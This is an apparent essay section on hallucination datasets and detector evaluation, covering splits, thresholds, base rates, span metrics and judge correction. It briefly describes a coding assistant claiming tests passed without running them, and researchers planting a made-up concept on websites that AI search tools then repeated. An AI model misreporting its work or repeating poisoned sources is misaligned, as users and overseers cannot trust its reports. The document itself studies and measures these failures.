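An answer can also match its source and still be false because the source is false. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a test in which researchers posted about a made-up concept on websites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools repeated it within a week, though most of the researchers' attempts on other topics failed. These errors were elicited, so they show that this can happen but not how often users see such answers. A dataset built by checking answers only against retrieved pages would label these answers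 correct.

Search tools can also attach true facts to the wrong person. In September 2026, a court in Aachen, Germany, ordered Google to stop spreading several AI Mode answers about a local doctor. When people searched for why he had left his post, AI Mode answered with a serious criminal allegation. According to Forrester's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce a False AI Answer*, the facts were about a different man. This single case doesn't show how often such errors occur. Datasets with injected errors often contain swapped names, but rarely a whole set of true facts about someone else.

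A model may also conclude that something doesn't exist because a search didn't find it. In May 2026, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.1 judge whether bibliography entries were genuine. Without tools, it rejected 41.1% of the real entries. When it could run up to five searches in scholarly databases, it rejected 47.8%, because it tended to reject an entry as soon as one search came back empty. The searches also raised the share of false entries it caught from 83.7% to 96.7%. But telling someone that a real paper doesn't exist is also a hallucination, and a dataset builder who injects errors into correct answers is unlikely to include this kind.

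### Errors that the answer alone doesn't reveal

Some errors are almost impossible to label from the final answer alone. A coding assistant might report that all tests passed when it never ran them, and the report would look the same as if it had.

RAGTruth and AuthenHallu are poorly suited to studying errors that carry over from one exchange to the next. RAGTruth contains only single answers to fixed tasks. AuthenHallu leaves out topics dominated by code and has only two exchanges per conversation. When one answer in an AuthenHallu conversation is wrong, the other tends to be wrong too, but a difficult subject could explain this as well as a carried-over mistake. Kim and colleagues mention HalluHard, a 2026 benchmark by Fan and colleagues that tests whether models support their claims with citations over longer conversations.

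HaluEval-Wild includes 100 confused or mistaken questions, but it kept only those that a weak model failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often models accept a false premise in ordinary use.

A builder who wants to cover these errors has to save more than the answer.

| Error | What the annotator needs | Difficulty with injecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have run code or finished a task | The commands, their output and the resulting files | The builder needs a real run for the claim to contradict |
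| Inventing a software package | The package registry on the date of the answer, since someone may later register the name | Made-up names may not resemble the ones models invent |
| Accepting a false premise | Evidence about the question as well as the answer | The question has to be wrong too |
| Building on an earlier mistake | The whole conversation | Editing one answer leaves the later ones unchanged |

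## Using the dataset to test hallucination detectors

A detector can score well on a test by recognizing the document or the type of task instead of the error. The following procedure guards against this.

1. Split the data by source document, so that all answers based on one document land on the same side.
2. Train the detector on one part, choose its threshold on a second, and keep a third for the test.
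3. Report the true-positive and false-positive rates along with precision, F1 and the base rate. Give them separately for each task.
4. Score trivial rules on the same items, such as flagging every answer.
5. Run the detector on a second dataset without changing its settings.

### Splits and thresholds

RAGTruth has six answers to every question, one from each of six models. If a random split puts four of them in the training data and two in the test data, a detector can learn that models tend to hallucinate on a certain passage and then recognize that passage in the test data. TRIVIA+ avoids this by splitting the data by reference text. For the same reason, each AuthenHallu dialogue should stay entirely in either the training data or the test data.

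Many detectors produce a score, so the tester has to choose a threshold above which an answer is flagged. *LettuceDetect* used 0.5. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* chose thresholds on the test data, because the validation data had a different share of hallucinated answers. But someone using the detector on new answers has no labels for tuning the threshold.

In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of tuning inflates a score. They tried 36 settings for a chain of detectors and reported the best. Then they chose the setting on four fifths of the items and scored it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been held out once. The score fell by at most 0.52 percentage points. The inflation was small because they tuned only two numbers on at least 1,600 items per task. It could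 be much larger on a dataset the size of AuthenHallu.

### Six judges on real conversations

Ren and colleagues gave every question and answer in AuthenHallu to six open models, along with a definition of hallucination but no examples. The false-positive rates and balanced accuracies below are calculated from their published precision and recall. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated answers that a model flags and the share of sound answers that it passes.

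| Judge | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 64.5% | 17.1% | 63.3% | 63.9% | 73.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72.1% | 28.2% | 53.9% | 61.7% | 71.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 49.8% | 19.5% | 53.9% | 51.8% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0% | 18.8% | 54.4% | 51.6% | 65.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% | 15.8% | 56.9% | 50.8% | 65.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.9% | 7.8% | 62.0% | 38.5% | 60.0% |
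| Best vote of three | 65.7% | 20.0% | 60.0% | 62.7% | 72.9% |
| Flag every answer | 100% | 100% | 31.4% | 47.8% | 50.0% |

F1 overrates the trivial rule of flagging every answer. The rule beats Mistral-7B on F1 and nearly matches three other judges, but it doesn't help a user distinguish hallucinated answers from sound ones. Mistral-7B does, since it is 3.6 times as likely to flag a hallucinated answer as a sound one. All six judges beat the rule on balanced accuracy, which gives it 50% on any dataset.

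A perfect score isn't a realistic target either. Pairs of AuthenHallu's annotators had an average F1 of 73.8% against each other, about ten points higher than the best judge's.

Voting didn't help. The best of the three combinations that Ren and colleagues tried had a lower F1 than Qwen-3-32B alone, and a vote of five models scored only 58.9%. They conclude that the models tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority often confirms an error instead of correcting it.

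They also showed the judges the first exchange of each dialogue when the judges evaluated the second. F1 fell by 1.5 to 3.5 points for five models and rose by 0.4 points for Qwen-3-32B. These changes come only from the second answers, which are half the total, because the judges still evaluated the first exchange on its own. Qwen-3-32B raised 24 fewer false alarms but made 10 fewer correct flags. Llama-3.1-8B made 31 more correct flags but raised 133 more false alarms. It may have counted errors in the first answer against the second.

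### Stronger judges in 2026

Those six judges are all weak by current standards. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, and five decision models, which choose a verdict from a fixed list and give a probability for it instead of writing text. The table shows these models' results on the 2,675 answers in RAGTruth's test split.

| Judge | Hallucinated answers missed | Sound answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
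|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% |
| Perplexity Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% |
| jev (TypeSafe AI) | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% |
| d1 (Liquid AI) | 41% | 7% | 75.8% |
| clef (Cloudflare) | 60% | 3% | 68.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 2% | 70% | 64.0% |

The top three detectors have nearly the same balanced accuracy, but they would behave very differently in use. If 50 of 1,000 answers contained an error, GPT-6 Sol would catch about 47 of them and raise 274 false alarms, while Perplexity Decider would catch 34 and raise 30. A hospital might prefer GPT-6 Sol and a search engine might prefer Perplexity Decider, but balanced accuracy alone wouldn't help either choose.

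The false-positive rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Sol is probably too high, because they used RAGTruth's original labels. Re-annotators later found errors in well over half of the same 2,675 answers, so many of the roughly 500 flags counted as false alarms may be correct.

Perplexity Decider often misses isolated and subtle errors. It flagged 96% of answers with three or more marked spans but only 57% of those with one. GPT-6 Sol flagged 91% of the answers with one marked span. Perplexity Decider flagged 42% of answers whose errors were all of the subtle types.

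A user can't easily trade GPT-6 Sol's false alarms for misses by raising the confidence threshold, because its stated confidence is nearly always high. Across all five kinds of error in the study, it gave a probability of at least 90% for 88% of its verdicts and for 69% of its wrong verdicts.

Majority voting among the three best decision models again did worse on RAGTruth than the best model alone. But a chain in which Perplexity Decider passed the answers it classified with the least confidence to a second model raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%, at a few percent of the cost of GPT-6 Sol.

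Liu and colleagues also compared two datasets of factual errors. GPT-4o injected the errors in HADTest. FAVABench has 460 passages written by ChatGPT and Llama models, in which people marked the errors. These passages are ordinary model output, although Belikova and Rykov classify FAVABench as synthetic. For statements that contradict known facts, GPT-6 Sol's balanced accuracy was 80.4% on HADTest and 67.3% on FAVABench, and the other five judges also did worse on FAVABench.

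GPT-6 Sol's score fell on FAVABench because it flagged 48% of the passages labeled as sound, compared with 12% in HADTest. Either it wrongly flags many of these passages or the annotators missed errors in them. It missed fewer contradictions in FAVABench (17%) than in HADTest (28%), so the lower score isn't evidence that natural contradictions are harder to detect. Natural errors do seem harder to detect when they are invented or unverifiable facts, since it missed 41% of those in FAVABench and 8% in HADTest.

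### Long documents

In the TRIVIA+ experiments, F1 fell for every detector when the article was over 5,000 characters, and the researchers conclude that all of them degrade sharply on long texts. But 27.8% of the answers for these long articles were hallucinated, compared with 40.0% for articles under 1,000 characters, and a lower base rate reduces F1 by itself. The last column shows how far F1 would have fallen if each detector's true-positive and false-positive rates had stayed at their overall values.

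| Detector | F1, under 1,000 characters | F1, 1,000 to 5,000 | F1, over 5,000 | Fall from short to long | Fall expected from base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude judge | 71.2 | 72.2 | 62.1 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude judge with examples | 71.1 | 73.2 | 59.4 | 12 | 10 |
| Claude judge, improved prompt | 70.1 | 72.5 | 53.5 | 17 | 10 |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 70.0 | 63.2 | 50.6 | 19 | 11 |
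| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 72.5 | 70.2 | 50.4 | 22 | 9 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 73.9 | 73.2 | 50.8 | 23 | 8 |

The base rate accounts for the plain judge's entire fall, so there is no sign that long articles made it less accurate. The fine-tuned detector and SelfCheckGPT do seem to get worse on long articles. For the fine-tuned detector, this may be partly because the researchers had to drop the longest 16% of the training examples due to memory limits.

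These numbers are rough because the base rates describe all 3,224 answers, and the test split has only 645. If the split has the same mix, only about 55 of its hallucinated answers come with a long article. The researchers could resolve this uncertainty by publishing both error rates for each article length.

### A shortcut in RAGTruth

Some detectors use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Usually a small classifier called a probe learns which activation patterns go with hallucinated answers. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that a property of the RAGTruth dataset explained much of the success of several such detectors.

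ReDeEP, one of the detectors tested, measures how much a model draws on the supplied text and how much on its own memory. On answers from Llama-2-7B, a small open model, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.732 over the whole test set. Within individual tasks, its AUROC was 0.636 for question answering, 0.577 for summaries and 0.395 for business descriptions, the last of which is worse than guessing.

The overall figure can be higher than all three because it also compares answers from different tasks. Business descriptions contain far more errors, so a detector can raise its overall figure by giving them higher scores, even if it doesn't separate good descriptions from bad ones.

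Dubanowska and colleagues tested this with a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. The published rates imply that Llama-2-7B's 450 test answers include 150 business descriptions, of which 123 are hallucinated, and 300 other answers, of which 103 are. The rule therefore catches 123 of 226 hallucinated answers (54.4%) and wrongly flags 27 of 224 sound ones (12.1%). For a yes-or-no rule,

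AUROC = (1 + true-positive rate − false-positive rate) / 2 = (1 + 0.544 − 0.121) / 2 = 0.712

This score nearly matches ReDeEP's and slightly beats the 0.704 of SAPLMA, a trained probe. A detector could easily follow the same rule, because the prompts for business descriptions contain JSON data, and a simple probe on Llama-2-7B's activations identified those prompts perfectly. The other detectors may not use this shortcut, but their overall scores can't rule it out.

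The shortcut can also inflate the scores of detectors that read only text. LettuceDetect's F1 is 88.5% on business descriptions and 70.2% on question answering. But flagging every business description would give an F1 of up to 78%, while flagging every answer would give only about 30%. LettuceDetect is therefore much more useful on question answering, even though its F1 is lower there.

### Moving a detector to other data

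Dubanowska and colleagues also tested detectors outside their training data. Detectors they trained or tuned on RAGTruth had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55 on answers to questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. ReDeEP has settings to tune but no probe to train. Its AUROC on another dataset, Dolly, fell from 0.622 to 0.501 when they used the settings that suited RAGTruth.

Part of the failure on SQuAD may come from the labels. People marked unsupported details in RAGTruth, while a language model labeled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with reference answers. But simple probes also did little better than chance when they were trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another, even though the labeling rules were the same.

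*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results with probes that detect invented names, dates and citations in long answers. The best probe for Llama-3.3-70B, which also makes small adjustments to the model, had an AUROC of 0.905 on questions like those in its training data and 0.906 on medical questions it wasn't trained on. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained it on about 25,000 answers with the invented details marked, whereas Dubanowska and colleagues used one label per answer. This may explain some of the difference in results.

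Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, supplied the labels for both training and testing, so the probes may have learned some of its mistakes. One person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 84% of them. The prompts also partly elicited the errors by asking for as many specific details as possible. Even so, the best probes caught only about 70% of the invented details in long answers at a 10% false-positive rate.

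### Whose text the detector reads

A dataset of saved text contains no activations. If the builder kept the full prompt and the model is open, testers can recover them by running the text through the same model again. This isn't possible for GPT-4's answers in RAGTruth, because outsiders have no access to GPT-4's internals. Testers can run the answers through another model instead, but its activations show how that model processes the text, not what happened when GPT-4 wrote it. Belikova and Rykov therefore want testers to state when they have substituted another model.

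A probe works only on the model it was trained for. *CHORD* (2026) describes a small test with three models of about the same size, whose activations have the same number of dimensions. Probes trained on one model's activations did well on that model but fell almost to chance on the other two. This makes sense because the same dimension can represent different things in different models.

Probe performance drops much less when the text comes from a different model but the model reading it stays the same. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for each of five models on that model's own answers, then tested each probe while its model read the other models' answers. AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. They also trained a probe for Mistral-Small-24B on answers by Llama-3.1-8B, and it came within 0.02 of one trained on Mistral's own answers. A builder can therefore reuse labeled text from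 one model to train a probe for another. Outputs from the monitored model are still better for the final test, since they contain the errors the probe will have to detect.

The TRIVIA+ paper reports a similar check with ReDeEP on RAGTruth. With Llama-2-7B as the reader, AUROC was 0.747 on its own answers and 0.737 on those of all six models. With Llama-2-13B, it fell from 0.798 to 0.727. These scores combine all tasks, though, so the business-description shortcut may have kept them high. On TRIVIA+, which has no business descriptions, ReDeEP scored only about 0.6. The long articles also lowered its score there, because 14% to 22% of the answers didn't fit in memory and got a neutral score.

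Two papers from 2026 suggest that a change of dataset affects a detector more than a change of model. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* tests a detector on models it wasn't trained on. Within the same dataset, the detector beat a simple measure of the model's confidence in 17 of 18 cases. When the dataset changed as well, it no longer beat that measure on average.

The detector in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.840 on models in its training data and 0.808 on models left out of it. GPT-4 was the hardest, at 0.781. When the researchers trained on PsiloQA's elicited errors and tested on RAGTruth's natural ones, AUROC was 0.744. Training on RAGTruth and testing on PsiloQA gave 0.634. They attribute the difference to PsiloQA's much larger number of hallucinated tokens, but PsiloQA may simply be a harder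 test set. Still, the result shows that training on elicited errors can help a detector find natural ones.

There is less evidence on training probes with errors that a model made on request. Papernotes' *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* summarizes a comparison of probes trained on natural behavior, prompted behavior and other models' text. Probes for behavior that is evident in the text were robust, while those for deception and other behavior that depends on intent often failed in new settings. The study wasn't about hallucination, but it suggests that a probe trained on requested errors might learn to detect that the model is following an instruction, instead of detecting the error.

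### Scoring marked spans

Marking the hallucinated spans in an answer is harder than judging the answer as a whole, and detectors usually score lower on it. On RAGTruth, LettuceDetect's F1 is 79.2% for whole answers but 58.9% for spans. Span scores also depend on how the tester counts partial matches.

In the ultrasound item from RAGTruth, the annotators marked "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", which is 58 characters long. Suppose a detector marks only "20 and 32", which is nine. Exact matching gives it no credit. Character F1 counts shared characters, so precision is 9/9, recall is 9/58, and

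character F1 = 2 × 9 / (9 + 58) = 27%

The detector found the mistake, and a reader might even prefer its shorter span. Belikova and Rykov propose Span Coverage F1 for such cases. Its precision is the share of the detector's spans that lie entirely inside an annotated span, and its recall is the share of annotated spans that contain at least one of the detector's spans. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, so "20 and 32" scores 100%. But if the detector marked the whole annotated span plus one extra word, it would score zero, although its character F1 would be well over 90%.

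Belikova and Rykov tested how much the choice of metric matters by scoring human annotators as if they were detectors. They used 154 English answers from Mu-SHROOM, each with spans marked by several annotators. They compared each annotator's spans first with the characters that a majority of the other annotators had marked, then with all the characters that any of the others had marked. They also tested an artificial detector that marks one character inside each annotated span.

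| Metric | Annotator against the majority | Annotator against all marks | One character per span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.057 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

The annotators themselves score 0.288 or 0.653 against the majority annotation, depending on the metric. A detector with an exact-match F1 of 0.3 on this dataset might therefore be about as good as a person. Builders should publish this human score for their own data. Without it, readers can't tell whether a detector's low score comes from poor detection or from unclear boundaries.

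The last column shows how to game the containment metric. Marking a single character in each span covers only 3.1% of the annotated text but earns a perfect score. A real detector isn't given the spans, but it could raise its score by shrinking every mark to its most suspicious character, though such small marks would be useless to a reader. Belikova and Rykov recommend also reporting a metric that measures overlap, such as character F1.

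Neither metric is informative about answers without errors, since those answers have no annotated spans to match. The tester should report separately how often the detector marks something in them.

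## Using the dataset to measure how often a model errs

A dataset's labels describe only the models that wrote its answers. To measure another model, a builder has to give it the same passages, questions and instructions, then have people label what it writes.

The new labels also have to follow the same standard as the old ones. The people who re-annotated RAGTruth marked far more errors than the original annotators did. If they had labeled only a new model's answers, that model would have looked worse than the old models just because its annotators marked more errors. A simple safeguard is to mix some old answers in with the new ones, without telling the annotators, and check that the old answers get roughly the same labels as before.

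### OpenAI's test on production-like prompts

A company that runs a chatbot can test new models on prompts that resemble what its users ask. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model, describes such a test. The models could search the web while answering prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A judge model, also with web access, extracted the factual claims from each answer and looked for major and minor errors.

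The first three columns of figures below come from OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* in the card. The last column can be calculated from them if the claim rate is measured over all of a model's claims together.

| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
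| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| gpt-5-main, a faster model | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |

The two rates for gpt-5-thinking are nearly equal only because the claim rate includes minor errors, which the response rate leaves out. The model made about one wrong claim in every three responses, so as many as 34% of its responses could contain an error of some kind.

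OpenAI checked the judge by having people assess extracted claims, and they agreed with the judge on 75% of them. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the judge tended to catch more real errors than people did. This is believable because Cecil and Freedman found the same with medical answers.

The 75% agreement figure is harder to interpret. The judge flagged at most 12.9% of any model's claims. If people had checked a random sample of all the claims and disagreed with the judge on 25%, they must have found errors in at least 12% of the sample that the judge had accepted. That doesn't fit with a judge that catches more errors than people do, so the sample probably contained extra flagged claims. Either way, we can't tell from an agreement figure how often the judge misses an error or raises a false alarm. People who see only the extracted claims also can't notice any that the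 judge left out.

The card's account of the test leaves out the number of prompts, how OpenAI sampled them, and any margin of error. The margin on the 4.8% would be about 3 percentage points with 200 prompts and about 0.6 with 5,000.

ChatGPT searches the web by default, but many programs that use OpenAI's models through the API don't, so OpenAI also ran tests with search turned off. It took prompts from LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about people, places and concepts, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. The o3 model listed the claims in each answer, then checked them in batches of ten with a browsing tool. By this measure, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, both with and without search. Since o3 was judging its own answers, it would more likely have overlooked its errors than exaggerated them, so the gap is probably real. This comparison doesn't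 show how much search helps either model. To show that, a builder has to publish each model's error rate with and without search, on the same prompts.

### Errors per claim, per response and per question

The card also reports results without web search on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The table below compares gpt-5-thinking with its smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, on the assumption that the card's error rates are shares of all the questions.

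| | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 55% | 22% |
| Wrong | 40% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 42% | 54% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 89% | 33% |

The small model answers far fewer questions correctly than the larger model, but it declines to answer more than half the time. Its error rate is therefore lower than the larger model's if we divide errors by all questions, higher if we divide by the questions attempted, and much lower if we divide by the questions not answered correctly.

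Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses the last of these denominators. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, and it calls this figure the hallucination rate. The figure is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong, which also depends on how many questions the model gets right. A model that gets 90% of questions right and guesses on 59% of the rest is wrong on 5.9% of all questions. If it gets only half right and guesses at the same rate, it is wrong on 29.5%. Neither figure would be its error rate in ordinary use, where people ask different questions and the model can often look things up.

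Claim and response error rates can also change by different amounts when answers get longer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. The 23% presumably means that wrong claims became 23% rarer. Taken literally, the figure would be possible only if at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct.

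A made-up example shows how much longer the answers would have to be. If a model makes ten claims per answer and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 40% of its answers contain an error. If that chance falls by 23%, to 3.85%, but the answers grow to 12 or 13 claims, the share of answers with an error falls by only 3%. The user gets more correct information but is almost as likely to receive some false information.

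A dataset builder can avoid most arguments about denominators by publishing the number of answers, claims, errors, and refusals. Readers can then calculate whichever rate they need.

### Harder prompts in 2026

OpenAI's more recent tests use prompts likely to produce errors. Its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 describes three sets: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations that users had flagged as containing an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A judge with web access again looked for errors. The larger new model, Sol, made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. The smaller one, Luna, made over 60% fewer on the medical, legal and financial questions but only about 30% fewer on the other two sets, so a single figure for its improvement would have been misleading.

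OpenAI warns that the error rates on these sets don't reflect how often errors occur in production, because it chose difficult prompts to make changes easier to detect. That is reasonable for a developer, since a test on which every model scores 99% is little help in choosing between them. But the public learns less than it did from the GPT-5 card, because a 60% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%.

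OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers only conversations that users flagged. It adds a second measure, whether the new model repeats the specific error the user complained about. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at very low reasoning settings, where the model spends little time thinking before it answers. An error rate therefore applies to a model at one setting, not to the model in general. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026), for GPT-6.1 Terra, also has a section on user-flagged cases.

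A test's name isn't a reliable guide to what it measures. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". It lists the benchmark under alignment, and elsewhere describes Astra as three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities. The two scores have almost exactly that ratio, so the benchmark probably covers false claims about what the model can do, such as claiming access to a tool it doesn't have, rather than errors about the world.

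These scores also changed after publication. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) used archived copies of the announcement to show that Astra's score went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. A few points hardly matter for a score of 90%, but they are as large as Astra's entire hallucination rate. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out to Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items.

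### Correcting for an imperfect judge

All these rates depend on a judge model, and a judge's flags aren't the same as errors. If we know how often the judge is wrong, we can correct for it. Let *p* be the true share of answers with an error. The judge flags a share TPR of those answers and a share FPR of the sound ones, so

flagged rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

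On TRIVIA+, the Claude judge had a true-positive rate of 82% and a false-positive rate of 29%. If it flags 40% of a new model's answers, and those rates still apply,

*p* = (0.40 − 0.29) / (0.82 − 0.29) = 0.21

So about 21% of the answers contain an error, roughly half the share that the judge flagged. This judge would flag 29% of answers even from a model that never erred. If it flags less than 29%, the formula gives a negative error rate, which usually means that the judge's false-positive rate is below 29% on the new answers.

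False alarms also make improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose one model errs in 10% of its answers and its successor in 5%. The judge flags 34.3% of the first model's answers and 31.7% of the second's. The error rate has halved, but the share of answers flagged has dropped by only 8%.

The correction is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. With the same 40% of answers flagged, the estimated share of answers that contain an error is 26% if the false-positive rate is 25%, but 14% if it is 33%.

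### Why the judge needs checking on each new model

A judge's error rates vary between datasets, so a builder can't measure them once and reuse them. GPT-6 Sol, for example, flagged passages labeled as sound at a rate four times as high in FAVABench as in HADTest.

The true-positive rate can change because better models leave fewer errors in each faulty answer. Perplexity Decider caught 68.5% of RAGTruth's hallucinated answers overall, but only 57% of those with a single marked span. Suppose it flags 20% of a new model's answers, and its false-positive rate is still 3.2%. Using the 68.5% rate, we would estimate that 26% of the new model's answers are faulty. If each faulty answer has just one error, the 57% rate applies and the correct figure is 31%.

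The false-positive rate can change too, because a longer answer gives the judge more correct claims to misjudge. Data preparation may also affect it. In tests on representative ChatGPT prompts, OpenAI found more fabricated facts from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-5.4 Thinking, but suspected that its software for removing personal details was causing false positives, possibly at different rates for the two models.

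People therefore have to label some of the new model's answers, and the formula is then no longer the best way to use their labels. Suppose the judge flags 800 of 2,000 new answers, and people label a random 300 of the 2,000 and find errors in 62.

| Method | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 21% | ±4.6 points |
| Human labels used only to estimate the judge's rates, then the formula | 21% | ±10 points |
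| Human error rates among flagged and passed answers, weighted 40% and 60% | 21% | ±4.2 points |

The formula does worst because it divides by 0.53, which nearly doubles any mistake in the estimated rates. With this judge, the weighted method from the earlier example of 10,000 stored answers barely improves on ignoring the judge. With a judge that caught 94% of errors and wrongly flagged 5% of sound answers, the interval would shrink to ±2.8 points. The formula is still useful when nobody can label the new answers and the judge's rates come from a large set of very similar answers.

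None of this corrects for errors that the human labelers miss.

### Keeping the prompts current

Facts change after a builder writes the reference answers, so each reference needs the date someone confirmed it and, where possible, the date it stopped being true. A judge that searches the web may also apply today's facts to an answer written six months ago. The builder should tell the judge when the answer was written and save the pages the judge relied on.

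Published prompts and answers can also leak into the training data of later models, which may then repeat the right answer without being any more reliable on other questions. One check is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, because it was concerned that models might have already seen the older flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original test and 39% on an internal version using flaws from the previous three months. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so we can't attribute the whole drop to leakage.

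Comparing scores on old and new factual questions can also mislead, because a model without search will do worse on events after its training data ends, whether or not the old questions leaked. The comparison is fairer if the new questions cover facts from before that date that are as obscure as those in the old questions. Builders can also keep part of the set private from the start and compare scores on the public and private parts. If the model can search, they should check its search records, because it may have found the published answers online.

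Testing a new model on prompts that an older model failed on, such as those from HaluEval-Wild's filter or OpenAI's user-flagged conversations, can exaggerate the improvement. Suppose a model gets a random 10% of its answers wrong, a different 10% each time. If it answers the prompts it failed on again, it will fail on only 10% of them, and so appear to have cut its errors by 90% without changing. The older model therefore has to answer the prompts again alongside the new one. This removes the effect of luck, but the new model still has an advantage because the prompts were selected for the older model's failures and not its own. Once the new model is in use, the builder can collect its failures too and run both models on both sets.

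People's questions also change, so a dataset meant to represent current use needs new prompts from time to time. An older model should answer the new prompts too. Suppose it erred on 10% of the old prompts and errs on 14% of the new ones, while its successor errs on 7% of the new ones. The successor's 7% should be compared with the older model's 14%, because the new prompts are harder.

Running an old model again also tests the procedure. When OpenAI has a new model rewrite the last reply in real conversations, it has the old model do the same and compares the results with the old model's original replies. The rate of unwanted behavior sometimes differs noticeably between the old model's rewritten and original replies, which OpenAI takes as a sign that its estimates are biased. Reconstructing the original conditions, such as the tools a model had, is difficult.

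### When a fixed set is enough

A fixed set of prompts works well for tracking one deployed product. A company whose chatbot answers questions about company policies could ask it the same 500 questions after every update, with the same judge and settings, and have people check the answers whose verdict changed. Leakage into a future model's training data is a minor concern if the questions stay private. The company can update the reference answers when a policy changes.

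Using the same questions before and after an update also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose 50 of the 500 answers were wrong before the update and 68 were wrong after it. If these came from two separate sets of questions, the difference could be due to chance. With the same questions, we can also count how many answers changed in each direction. Suppose 30 went from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. If the update had made no difference, we would expect about as many changes in each direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

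The company shouldn't advertise 68 / 500 = 13.6% as the share of its customers who get a wrong answer, unless it drew the questions at random from what customers currently ask. It should also replace the 500 questions once its developers have used the failures to fix the product, because the product may then do better on them than on other questions.
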